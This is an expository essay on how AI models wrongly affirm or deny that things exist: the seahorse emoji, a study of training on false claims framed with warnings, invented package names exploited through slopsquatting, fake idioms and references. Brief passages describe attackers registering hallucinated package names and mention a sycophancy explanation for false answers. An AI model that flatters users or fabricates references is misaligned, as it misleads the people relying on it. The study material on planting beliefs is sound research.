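A real seahorse emoji would score 15 and get about 97 percent of the probability. Without one, the horse and fish emojis get most of it, so the model may write a different animal each time it tries. Once it has written a horse, it predicts the next token from text that includes the horse. It is then likely to correct itself and try again, and the new attempt fails in the same way.

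This account is plausible, but *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) cautions that the logit lens gives suggestive rather than causal evidence. It shows which tokens a hidden state resembles. Showing that the combination causes the model to produce the wrong animals would require a steering experiment like those on Gemma.

### Two separate errors

The missing symbol does not explain why the models answered yes, because they usually did so before trying to write the emoji, and Vogel did not ask for one. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) argues that this is not an ordinary hallucination, because the model has a specific target output but cannot produce it. That fits the series of wrong animals, but the "yes" that comes first is an ordinary false statement.

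The failure to write the symbol was good evidence that it does not exist. These models write the horse, squid and tropical fish emoji without difficulty, so they could probably have written a seahorse if Unicode had one. This is the "I would have known" inference, and the working fish emoji has the same role as the shopper's mandarin. Claude Sonnet 4's own reply contained this evidence, but the model attributed the failure to its display. The inference would be weaker for a recent addition such as the lighthouse, which a model might be unable to write because it rarely appeared in its training data.

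Why the models answered yes is less clear. Vogel offers two possible explanations in her post, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* The models may have picked up the belief from the many people who hold it, including Reddit and TikTok users who discuss at length an emoji they are sure they remember. Or people and models may have reached it independently, because Unicode has so many other sea creatures that a seahorse seems bound to be included. Tangermann blames a tendency to please the user, but a plain yes-or-no question gives little indication of which answer the user would prefer.

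Neither popular belief nor resemblance to existing emoji is a good guide to what is on the official emoji list. The Unicode Consortium does not accept petitions or social media posts as evidence of demand. It also counts against a proposal if its main argument is that similar emoji already exist, and someone who infers a seahorse emoji from the squid and lobster emoji is making the same argument.

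The problem was f, the coverage formula's term for the chance that an invented thing seems familiar. If most models think the seahorse emoji is real, their lack of doubt is very weak evidence that it exists. Checking the complete list of emoji could have corrected them, but they answered from memory.

### Training on documents that call a claim false

Many web pages explain that there is no seahorse emoji. Experiments from 2026 suggest that whether a model learns this from them may depend on how they are written. Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues invented six false claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document warning that the content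 was false and that nobody should believe it.

They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from Alibaba, on the documents about each claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions about its claim, of four types, to check that it had not just learned to repeat a sentence. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

| What the model was given | Belief rate |
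|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on documents that present the claim as true | 92.4% |
| Training on the same documents with warnings that the claim is false | 88.6% |
| Training on documents that also give the true version of events | 39.9% |
| The documents with warnings, in the prompt instead of in training | 15.3% |

The warnings had almost no effect in training, although they mostly worked when the same documents were in the model's prompt. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues call this negation neglect. It persisted even when they put a warning directly before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim, and it also appeared in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1. Labelling the documents as fiction did not help either. In a smaller Qwen model, the belief rate stayed above 97 percent with this and similar labels.

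Putting the denial into the sentence itself did help, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". With documents written this way, the belief rate was 0 percent for one claim and 7 percent for another, that an invented man called Brennan Holloway is a dentist. The model denied this in open-ended answers but still tended to write "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank, because the documents had so often mentioned him alongside dentistry.

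In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on the documents with warnings together with 150 questions whose answers did not endorse the claim. The model learned to treat the claim as false. When they removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model soon began to treat the claim as true again. A model can thus represent such a claim as false, but ordinary training on these documents tends to make it accept the claim.

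All of this may have contributed to the seahorse answers, but that is only a hypothesis. The experiments used invented claims and trained heavily on documents about a single claim, whereas a model's original training mixes a few pages about emoji with text on many other subjects. Some articles about the seahorse resemble the documents with warnings, since they describe people's vivid memories of the emoji at length and state separately that the memories are false. But "there is no seahorse emoji" puts the denial in the sentence itself, and models learned well from denials in that form. Sincere claims by many people that the emoji exists might also be enough to explain the answers. Researchers could test the hypothesis by training one copy of a model on debunking articles about some other missing emoji and another copy on plain denials, then asking both whether that emoji exists.

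### Answers from newer models

By the spring of 2026, newer models were answering correctly. *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, by the software company Opper, put the question to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro. All five chose "no" from the options yes, no and maybe. The leading models of late 2026 probably answer the same way.

This does not show that models have become better at judging what is on the list. The seahorse emoji became famous in 2025 because chatbots got it wrong, so much more text now explains that it does not exist. Sonar Pro cited some of that text. A missing emoji that nobody has written about would be a better test.

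Three of the five models also based their answer on version 15.1 of the Unicode standard, although versions 16.0 and 17.0 had come out by then. They were right about the seahorse, but the same reasoning would have led them to deny the existence of every emoji added in those two versions.

### Invented package names

Software registries are also complete lists, but they change much faster than the emoji list. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a name is not in a registry, nobody can install a package of that name from it. But anyone with an email address can add a package within minutes, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. In July 2026 PyPI had about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million.

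Language models that write code often call for packages that do not exist. In the best-known measurement, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names in total.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same programming tasks to five newer models in April 2026. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. The large gap between open and commercial models had gone, with DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, at 4.8 percent. But the best new model was no better than GPT-4 Turbo, the best in the earlier study, which had a rate of 3.59 percent. The new models had no access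 to the registries, and an assistant that looks up each name before using it could avoid most of these errors.

All five models invented 104 of the same names. More than half of these differ by one character from the name of a real package, so they look more like misspellings than pure inventions. Others probably come from tutorials that call a package by an informal name, since every model's training text would contain such tutorials.

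### When the list is out of date

The first versions of Churilov's study also falsely denied that some packages existed, because Churilov counted a name as invented if it was missing from package lists compiled in 2025, months before the models wrote their code. In November 2026 Churilov rechecked the names against the live registries and recorded when each existing package had first appeared.

| Result of the live check | Names |
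|---|---|
| Did not exist when the model used it, and still did not | 2,257 |
| Did not exist then, but someone registered it later | 25 |
| Already existed when the model used it | 161 |
| Could not tell | 21 |

About one in fifteen of the names missing from the old lists belonged to a package that already existed when the model used the name. Churilov also removed 54 names that were correct in the code but differ from the name in the registry. For instance, Python programmers install the image library as Pillow but call it PIL in their code. Even when a list is complete, a search can fail if it uses a thing's other name. These and other corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

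The new procedure is a good model for denials in general. Churilov queried each registry by two methods, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if every query returned a "no such package" result. Server errors, timeouts and disagreements counted as unknown. A coding assistant could follow the same rule and abstain when a lookup fails for technical reasons, since a failed connection is not evidence about whether the package exists.

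An assistant that answers from memory can be out of date, like those old lists. If a developer asks for version 5 of a library and the assistant's training text ends at version 4, the assistant has no basis for calling version 5 a mistake, and it may do harm by "correcting" the code to use the older version. Churilov measured only invented names, so the study gives no rate for this kind of false denial. The remedy is still to check the registry, because registries list versions as well as names.

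### Invented names that become real

Once a model has invented a package name, someone can register that name, publish malicious code under it, and wait for programmers to install the package on a model's advice. This is called *slopsquatting*, a word that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

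An accident helped Churilov measure how often people register invented names. The list of names that all five models had invented was mistakenly public from the end of April to November 2026. In roughly six months, people registered 1 of the 104 names on it and 24 of the 2,178 names that had stayed private, about 1 percent of each group. Publication had no visible effect, but the study was so small that it could have detected only a large one. At least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them to keep the names from attackers.

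Unlike emoji, packages can disappear from the official list, so a package's absence from today's registry does not show that it never existed. The models suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed.

A name's presence in the registry is also limited evidence. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector that checks whether a package exists on PyPI, then uses its name and registry details to judge whether it is suspicious. Half of the packages it flagged were already registered, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. This figure is much higher than Churilov's 1 percent because Raj and Sahu count such lookalikes as fabrications, whereas Churilov counts any package that already existed as real. A lookalike is worse for a programmer than an unregistered name. It would be false to say "There is no such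 package", even though the package that the model's code was supposed to use doesn't exist under that name.

Registering invented names could also interfere with attempts to fix the problem. Spracklen and other colleagues have tried to train models not to invent names, using the registry to label each name as valid or invented. They point out that if an attacker registers an invented name, its label changes to "valid", and the training would then reward the model for suggesting it.

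Someone with good intentions can also make an invented thing real. Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play and edit. In 2025 its co-founder Adrian Holovaty noticed odd screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the error logs. They contained ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written with ordinary keyboard characters. Holovaty (2025) explains in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* that the scanner was built for conventional sheet music. ChatGPT had been telling people that Soundslice could play tablature, and five to ten such images arrived each day for a month or two, according to PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development*.

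Soundslice then built the feature, which Willison (2025), in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, considers easier than persuading OpenAI to correct the chatbot. ChatGPT's claim was false when it sent people to the site, and it became true partly because so many of them believed it. A model that had correctly learned from older text that Soundslice could not import tablature would now be wrong to say so.

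## Invented words and idioms, and rare real words

"That is not a word" is harder to justify than "that is not an emoji". The Unicode Consortium decides which emoji exist, but no organisation has to approve a word. Words exist because people use and understand them, so there is no complete list of them.

The Real Academia Española publishes an unusually official dictionary of Spanish, and 23 academies across the Spanish-speaking world agree on changes to it. *How Many Words Does ChatGPT Know?* (Martínez, Merino-Gómez and colleagues, 2023) tested a chatbot on 91,168 words from this dictionary. Those words leave out most of what a Spanish speaker can correctly write, since a single verb has about 80 forms and the list contains only the infinitive. Editors also record words that people already use, so new slang or a technical term like *slopsquatting* is always in use for some time without being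 listed.

### Three claims about a word

Someone who says that a string of letters is not a word may mean only that a particular dictionary does not list it. Checking the current edition, under the base form and any other spellings, is enough to support that claim. But a dictionary does not list every word in the language. Some older spell checkers treated any word missing from their lists as an error. Their lists had "co-operation" only with a hyphen, so they changed "cooperation" to "Cupertino", the Californian city, and official documents went out mentioning the "South Asian Association for Regional Cupertino".

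A broader claim is that the word does not occur in recorded use. Supporting this claim requires searching a large body of text, and such searches are least reliable for rare words. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tests whether small models can define rare words, using a list of 429. Six of them had a frequency of zero in wordfreq, a database of word frequencies. An invented word would also score zero, so the researchers looked up all six in two other sources, the WordNet database and web2, a list drawn from a 1934 Webster's dictionary.

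The strongest claim is that the string could not be a word of the language. Searching cannot establish this, because it depends on the language's rules. *Bnick* fails in English because no English word begins with the sounds *bn*. *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026) describes screening made-up English words this way, rejecting any with consonant clusters that English words do not begin or end with. Strings that pass such tests are pseudowords, which *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) defines as strings that follow a language's spelling patterns but have no agreed meaning. Many of PhantomBench's blended terms are pseudowords that are absent from a huge collection of text but could be English words. The rules also have exceptions, since hardly any English word began with *vl* before *vlog*.

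Speakers also build words from meaningful parts. *The Learning Dynamics of Subword Segmentation for Morphologically Diverse Languages* (2025) calls a part productive if it can combine with others to form new words. English *un-* is productive, so anyone can attach it to an adjective and be understood, even if nobody has written the resulting word before.

### A word that existed only in the dictionary

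The 1934 Webster's defined *dord*, a word that nobody had used, as density in physics and chemistry. The entry came from a slip that the dictionary's chemistry editor, Austin Patterson, had sent in three years earlier. The slip read "D or d, cont./density", meaning that the letter D can abbreviate "density", but somebody read "D or d" as a single word. Nobody noticed the mistake until 1939, when an editor saw that the entry had no etymology.

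Lexicographers call this a ghost word. A chatbot that looked up *dord* in that edition would have confirmed a word that did not exist, and a second dictionary that had copied the entry would have seemed to support it. Better evidence would be examples of chemists using the word who had not got it from a dictionary. (By now *dord* does have a use, as the name of a famous mistake, so a bare denial would leave out the useful part.)

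### "You can't lick a badger twice"

In April 2025 people noticed that they could type any made-up phrase into Google, followed by "meaning", and get an explanation of it as though it were a familiar saying. The explanations came from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows above search results. Greg Jenner, a Bluesky user, tried "You can't lick a badger twice". According to Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), the overview confidently gave the meaning as you can't trick someone twice. Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got the explanation that a harmless or well-meaning person cannot stop a large, destructive event.

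These are sensible readings, and a person asked what the phrases might mean would probably say something similar. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* points out that the mistake was to assume the phrases were established. The word "meaning" in the search implies that they are, and the overview explained them on that basis.

When Android Authority tried phrases of its own, Google also reported on the same page that it found no results for the exact wording. That is strong evidence against a supposedly well-known English proverb, because proverbs keep a fairly fixed form and somebody would have written a common one down. It is weaker evidence against a local saying that people mostly speak aloud, or one that the user has slightly misquoted.

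Google replied that when people make "nonsensical or 'false premise' searches", its systems look for the most relevant results in the little web content available. It called searches with little relevant material "data voids" and said it had made changes to show fewer overviews for them. Leaving out the overview avoids both fabrication and false denial. But a search for a real saying that few people have written about is also a data void, so the person asking gets no help.

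Google's AI Overviews can now flag a search as a possible mistake instead of explaining it. In *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, Schwartz (2026) reports typing a string of nonsense in October 2026 and getting an overview that suggested it "might have been a typo or random keyboard input", with a question about what he needed. The hedge is appropriate because a strange string could be a product code. Schwartz doubts that this behaviour is new and complains that AI still rarely admits to not knowing. His examples were gibberish and misspellings, so they do not show whether an overview would still explain a well-formed but invented proverb.

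Like the seahorse emoji, the badger idiom is now too famous to be a fair test. Tangermann's *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice*, one of many articles about it, stated flatly that the idiom "doesn't exist". The article had good grounds, since Jenner had said he made the idiom up, which is much better evidence than a search that finds nothing. A chatbot asked about the phrase today should explain where it came from.

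### Two ways of asking about a fake idiom

*FFE-Hallu* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models on 200 fake Persian idioms and proverbs. Some were altered versions of real ones. For example, "The moon won't stay behind the clouds" became "The sun won't stay behind the clouds". GPT-4o wrote candidates for the others, imitating the structure or cultural references of Persian proverbs. Native speakers checked that none of the fakes appeared in dictionaries or natural use.

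Each model answered two questions about each fake, whether it was fake and whether it was real. The table shows the percentage of fakes each model accepted as real.

| Model | "Is it fake?" | "Is it real?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.5 | 72.0 |

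DeepSeek-V3 seems to have favoured "no" whatever the question, so its excellent score in the right-hand column may not show that it can spot fakes. When asked whether the fakes were fake, it also answered "no" 63 percent of the time. The paper's appendix swaps the two labels, and if the appendix is right, the model favoured "yes" instead. In either case, its answers depended heavily on the wording, and a "no" from it was poor evidence that it had recognised a fake.

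This part of the benchmark contained no real idioms, so it did not measure how often the models would have denied that a real one exists. Hosseini and colleagues had already collected 200 real idioms and proverbs for another task, and asking the models the same two questions about them would give that rate.

Web search only partly solved the problem. In the other tasks, models had to supply a Persian idiom, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search enabled, judged whether each answer was correct, a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or invented. It agreed with the native speakers on 65 to 79 percent of the answers, depending on the task and which model wrote them. GPT-4.1 also had web search when judging, but it often mistook invented idioms for real ones.

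### Real words that models reject

The best measurement of the opposite error, denying that a real word exists, is old. In 2023 Martínez and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 four yes-or-no questions about each of 91,168 Spanish words from the Real Academia's dictionary: whether it knew the meaning, whether the word was correct, whether it was valid, and whether it was in that dictionary. Answering "no" to the first question was only an abstention, but answering "no" to any of the other three was a false denial.

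The model answered that it did not know what about 20 percent of the words meant. It answered "no" to the other questions about 50 to 60 percent of the time. So for at least roughly three words in ten, it answered that it knew the meaning but that the word was not valid or not listed. In a sample of 100 words, the researchers found five for which the model gave an incorrect meaning. One was *lavacaras*, a flatterer, which the model defined as a basin for washing one's face. It apparently derived that meaning from the parts, "wash" and "faces", much as Google's overview did with the badger.

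The model would often have been wrong even if it had denied the existence of only the words it labelled as unknown. With a coverage of 0.80 and the same assumptions as in the earlier examples, about 65 percent of unrecognised words are real.

False denials were much rarer in a smaller test. In *Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Martínez, Conde and colleagues (2023) used vocabulary tests designed for people and asked seven models whether each item was an existing word. GPT-3.5 rejected only about 3 percent of the real Spanish words. The difference probably comes mostly from the choice of words. The Spanish test uses 60 words chosen to measure how well people know the language, while the full dictionary includes many archaic and regional ones. A low rate of false denials on a vocabulary test is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles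 the words for which people most need a dictionary.

The same test included invented words. Mistral 7B accepted every real Spanish word and every invented one, so it made no false denials, but its "yes" carried no information. GPT-4 accepted 18 percent of the invented Spanish words and none of the English ones. The specialists who compiled the test made two false denials themselves, since *vegada* and *capillo*, which they listed among the 30 Spanish "non-words", are in some dictionaries.

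Newer models have presumably learned many more dictionary words, and GPT-4 was already good at defining them. *Word Definitions from Large Language Models* (2023) examined the 50 words for which GPT-4's definitions differed most from Merriam-Webster's. GPT-4 answered that it did not know two, compared with 16 for GPT-3. But a larger vocabulary does not help with words that speakers form by rule and that few people have written down.

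Spicker discusses one of these, "ununderstandable". He could not find it in any mainstream dictionary, but it follows the same pattern as "unbelievable" and its meaning is obvious. Reddit users reported that some chatbots confidently denied it was a word, sometimes because it had no dictionary entry, and that others confused it with "misunderstandable". Spicker could not verify the reports, and nobody seems to have measured how common such denials are. If the reports are accurate, some chatbots went from saying that dictionaries do not list the word, which may be true, to saying that it is not a word.

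Reading a model's internal activity would not necessarily prevent confusion between real and invented words. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes probes that use the internal activity of several models to tell words from gibberish. Among other errors, one probe mistook "Unitarianism" for gibberish and "quadruropic" for a word.

### How people reject non-words

Psychologists study this in lexical decision experiments, in which people see strings of letters and decide as quickly as they can whether each is a real word. *How trial-to-trial learning shapes mappings in the mental lexicon* (2022) found that people take longer to reject non-words with many neighbours, which are real words with nearly the same spelling. *Ternace*, for example, is one letter away from *terrace*. Chen and colleagues review an experiment in which people were slower and less accurate when a related word came just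 before the non-word. How easily people reject a string thus seems to depend on how strongly it brings real words to mind.

Familiarity works in these experiments because the participants know most of the real words, but it would work badly elsewhere. Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that an average Spanish speaker recognises about 30,000 words, roughly a third of those in the dictionary. A speaker who rejected every unfamiliar string would wrongly conclude that the other two thirds don't exist. People usually avoid this mistake by looking the word up, because they know their vocabulary is limited.

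Researchers sometimes test whether language models can tell real words from invented ones. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) pairs a real word with an invented one and counts the model as right if it gives the real word the higher probability. This shows which string the model treats as more word-like. But one string would also score higher if both were real or both were invented, so the test doesn't show whether the model can judge a single string on its own, as it must to say that a word doesn't exist.

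Models may not share people's intuitions about what a word could mean, either. Chen and colleagues used data from 60 Italian speakers who had chosen which of two pseudowords was closer in meaning to a real word, such as whether *enfi* or *mavinchi* was closer to *alcolismo*, "alcoholism". A simple program that compares overlapping groups of letters matched individual people's choices 66 percent of the time. Five language models matched them 49 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models did somewhat better when the two options were real words. One possible reason is that models process text as tokens, which can split the parts of words that people notice. GPT-4o splits *glisten* into "g" and "listen", which breaks up the *gl* it shares with *glitter* and *glow*. If models miss cues like this, their judgment that a string looks wrong is weak evidence that it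 is impossible.

### Wording that fits the evidence

A chatbot relying only on memory can say "I don't recognise this saying." It should say "I find no record of this saying" only after a search, because the wording implies one, and it should preferably mention what it searched. It can then add a guess, labelled as one: "If someone said it to me, I would take it to mean that you can't fool the same person twice." To say "This saying does not exist", it needs stronger evidence, such as the inventor's own account of making it up. If a user presents a phrase as a famous English proverb, a thorough search would support "This does not seem to be an established proverb", which allows that the phrase may be a family joke or a line from an unpublished song.

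When asked about a single word, the chatbot can report what it has checked. For example, it can say "The current edition of the Academy's dictionary does not list it" if it has looked in that edition. For "ununderstandable", a good answer is that the word is rare and may not be in the user's dictionary, but that it follows a normal English pattern and means "impossible to understand".

In Indiana in the 1930s, people called a tough man "hard as dornick". The phrase sounds at least as invented as the one about the badger, but *dornick* is an American dialect word for a small stone. A chatbot that did not recognise the expression could truthfully say so and ask where the user had heard it.

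## Books, archive records and citations that cannot be found

Since chatbots became popular, more of the items that librarians and archivists cannot find have turned out never to have existed. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told the news site 404 Media that people have been asking for books invented by AI since GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022. The requests increased in the summer of 2025, after special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a reading list that included invented books attributed to real authors. The freelancer who produced the list had used AI and not checked the titles.

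A librarian can say with some confidence that a supposed novel by a well-known writer doesn't exist. Publishers announce these novels, shops sell them and libraries buy them, so one that is missing from all of these places is almost certainly not real. It is harder to rule out an archive record, because most of what archives hold exists in a single copy.

The International Committee of the Red Cross runs some of the world's most used research archives. In December 2025 it warned that chatbots were making up catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and whole platforms. Its *Important notice* adds that these tools always produce an answer and "cannot indicate that no information exists".

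Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default to answer a question about an invented person, and Gemma 2 2B often replied that real things did not exist. Models can also be far too ready to reject references. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2 labelled almost half of a set of genuine references from published papers as fake.

The warning is sounder if it means that a chatbot's reply does not indicate what an archive holds. A model's training text probably includes very few of the letters and reports in the ICRC's archive, and a web search finds only what archivists have put online. If the model replied that a file did not exist, it could be right only by luck.

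The ICRC explains that it may be unable to find a document because the reference is incomplete, another institution holds the document, or a chatbot made it up.

### What librarians conclude from a failed search

In Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15 percent of the reference questions the library receives by email. Some cite invented books and articles, and others cite invented letters or other original documents. Falls finds it "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". Many catalogues list a published book, but an archive may catalogue a box of letters without listing each one, so a catalogue search would not find a particular letter even if the archive held it. The library expects to limit the time its staff spend on such searches, so they will have to end some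 of them by saying that they could not find the record.

Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at Michigan State University Libraries, describes her approach in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*. She can't prove that an article doesn't exist, but she can say, "If this were a real article, here's where I'd expect to find it", and explain that it isn't there. This everyday use of the coverage inference also gives the person something to check, which may help when they doubt the librarian. Gizmodo reports Falls as saying that people often don't seem to believe librarians who tell them that a record does not exist.

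Marcyk also says that before ChatGPT she could be fairly certain that any citation someone sent her existed somewhere, even if it was hard to obtain. In the coverage formula, this means that the prior, e, was high. The table shows how much a lower prior changes what a failed search means. For illustration, it assumes that 99 percent of requested items used to be real and 60 percent are now, that a search finds 95 percent of real articles but only half of real archive documents, and that a search never produces a false match.

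| Item that the search did not find | Chance it is real, if 99% of requests are | Chance it is real, if 60% of requests are |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 83% | 7% |
| Unique archive document | 98% | 43% |

Experienced librarians were once right to keep looking for a missing article, and they may now be right to give up sooner, even though the catalogues haven't changed. With the archive document, it is reasonable to stop looking but not to say that the document doesn't exist.

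### Invented, garbled and unindexed

When nobody can find a cited work, it may never have been written, the citation may describe a real work incorrectly, or the citation may be correct but the work is missing from the index.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a convincing citation to a review article that does not exist. The article was supposedly published in 2022 and is about single-session mental-health treatments. The named lead author studies such treatments and has published with the two named co-authors. The volume and page numbers are plausible. The DOI, the unique identifier that publishers assign to an article, begins like those of other articles in the same journal, but it leads nowhere.

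Invented references also tend to name well-known researchers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an author name on a probably invented reference matched a real researcher, that researcher had on average 69 percent more publications than researchers credited in comparable genuine references. A famous name makes an invented paper more believable, but it should also make the paper easier to rule out, since famous researchers' publications are usually well documented.

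Garbled references are common too. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from an automatic alert that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted online in 2021 but not published in a journal. The reference placed it in *Nature* and gave a DOI that did not lead to it. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, found another garbled reference at a machine-learning conference. It gave the title of a real paper about an AI web-browsing agent but listed the authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith". Copying Haiku's answer about Andrej Karpathy into a bibliography would have produced a similar error, a real paper with the wrong author.

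Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews containing 176 references. Nearly 20 percent of the references (about 35) were fabricated, and 45 percent of the rest (more than 60) were to real works but had errors, often in the DOI. A reader who denied the existence of every work whose reference didn't check out would have been wrong most of the time.

"Cabanac published no such paper in *Nature*" is true, but "Cabanac wrote no such paper" is at best misleading. The useful answer identifies the preprint, as the dental journal did when it corrected the reference in March 2026. An unrecognisable reference may also have started from a real paper. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a commentary in July 2026 because most of its dozen or so references could not be traced. The researchers who wrote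 it said they had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of identifiers from PubMed, the main index of medical research, into formatted references. If the identifiers were correct, Copilot replaced many real papers with imaginary ones.

Some real works are not indexed, and a model that says they do not exist is wrong. They include articles in regional journals, especially those in languages other than English, and reports, theses and archive material. Retraction Watch describes a psychologist who knew that AI tools had put doubtful references into drafts of a paper and kept some to check later, in case they were "real but hard to find". That was a sensible reason not to delete them at once, but the psychologist says a draft that still contained false references then went to a journal by accident.

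### Checking a reference

Following the DOI takes a few seconds, and if it leads to the cited work, the work exists. If it leads nowhere or to a different article, the DOI is wrong, but that is weak evidence that the work doesn't exist. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research-data company Digital Science told Naddaf and Quill that AI invents DOIs for genuine references as well as fabricated ones. Many books and older articles have no DOI.

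A dead web address is also ambiguous, because the page may have existed and since been removed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate addresses that once worked from those that never did. An archived copy proves that the page existed. A missing copy is weaker evidence that the address never worked, because the archive doesn't save every page.

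The checker can then search for the title in a large index, such as Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, or OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. A single failed search proves little, as Zhao and colleagues' audit of 111 million references shows. Their program looked up each title in an index built from OpenAlex and a similar catalogue, Semantic Scholar, and failed to match 4.9 percent. After they set aside references to non-academic sources and corrected badly extracted titles, 1.54 percent remained unmatched. They then found some of these on Google Scholar. Most of the original failures were therefore due to the program or the index. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a similar result from an audit of computing-education papers. Semantic Scholar returned a match for about three quarters of the 904 references that the first stage could not link to a publication.

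If the reference names a journal, the journal's own contents pages are better evidence than any index. The journal decides what it publishes, so these pages are close to a complete list of its articles. If the cited volume has a different article on the cited pages, the reference is wrong as written. But the list covers only that journal, so a paper missing from it may still exist. Cabanac's preprint, for example, is not in any issue of *Nature*.

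For books, the best equivalent is a library catalogue, preferably one that combines the holdings of many libraries. It should include a book that a large publisher released two years ago, but it might not include a pamphlet or a privately printed family history. The catalogue can also show whether a journal exists. Vergano mentions requests for a *Journal of International Relief*, which some library would almost certainly have listed if it had existed.

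Asking the supposed author can also help, because an author is much more likely to remember writing a paper than a librarian is to have heard of it. Cabanac knew at once that something was wrong with the reference to his work. According to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to scholars about invented works cited under their names. One scholar, Sarah Richardson, had already seen invented citations in her students' work, but none attributed to her.

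These checks are of little use for an archive document, and the last resort is to ask the archivists. They may be able to tell whether a catalogue number follows a pattern the archive has ever used. If it doesn't, that is positive evidence that the reference is false, which is better evidence than another search that finds nothing.

*Testing Our Foundations* also requires positive evidence before it classifies a reference as hallucinated. Repeated manual searches must fail to find a publication record, and the researchers must be able to show that details in the reference are fabricated. A reference with a missing journal name or missing authors does not count if the remaining details are correct and identify a real work. This rule will miss some invented references, but it makes a false denial much less likely.

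In 2025, a federal judge in Washington could not find a case that a lawyer had cited. Courts have something close to a complete list of their own cases, and the judge had searched both the court's electronic docket and Westlaw, a large commercial database of decisions. According to The Washington Times (2025), the judge still called the case only "seemingly nonexistent" and gave the lawyer ten days to explain.

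### Counting invented references

The largest audit to classify individual references appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), they checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier. When an identifier led to the wrong paper but the cited work existed, they recorded a reference error. They counted a reference as fabricated only if the cited work was also missing from PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

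Limiting the audit to references with identifiers greatly reduces the problem of unindexed works. An obscure regional article may be missing from PubMed for many reasons, but a reference with a PubMed identifier should be there.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

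Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the main technical difficulty was false alarms. Only about one in 24,000 of the references was fabricated, so a checker that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in a thousand would have produced some 97,000 false alarms, or 24 for every real case. Topaz's team filtered the results several times and had people check a sample, and he puts the final accuracy at 91 percent. If that means 91 percent of the flagged references were fabricated, about 360 of the 4,046 are genuine works.

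Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by tracking the overall rate of unmatched references instead of judging whether each one was invented. Some references had always failed to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, but the rate was fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers used that rate as a baseline and attributed the later increase to AI. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, a website where scientists post preprints, and 1.91 percent on SSRN, a similar site for the social sciences. They estimated that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

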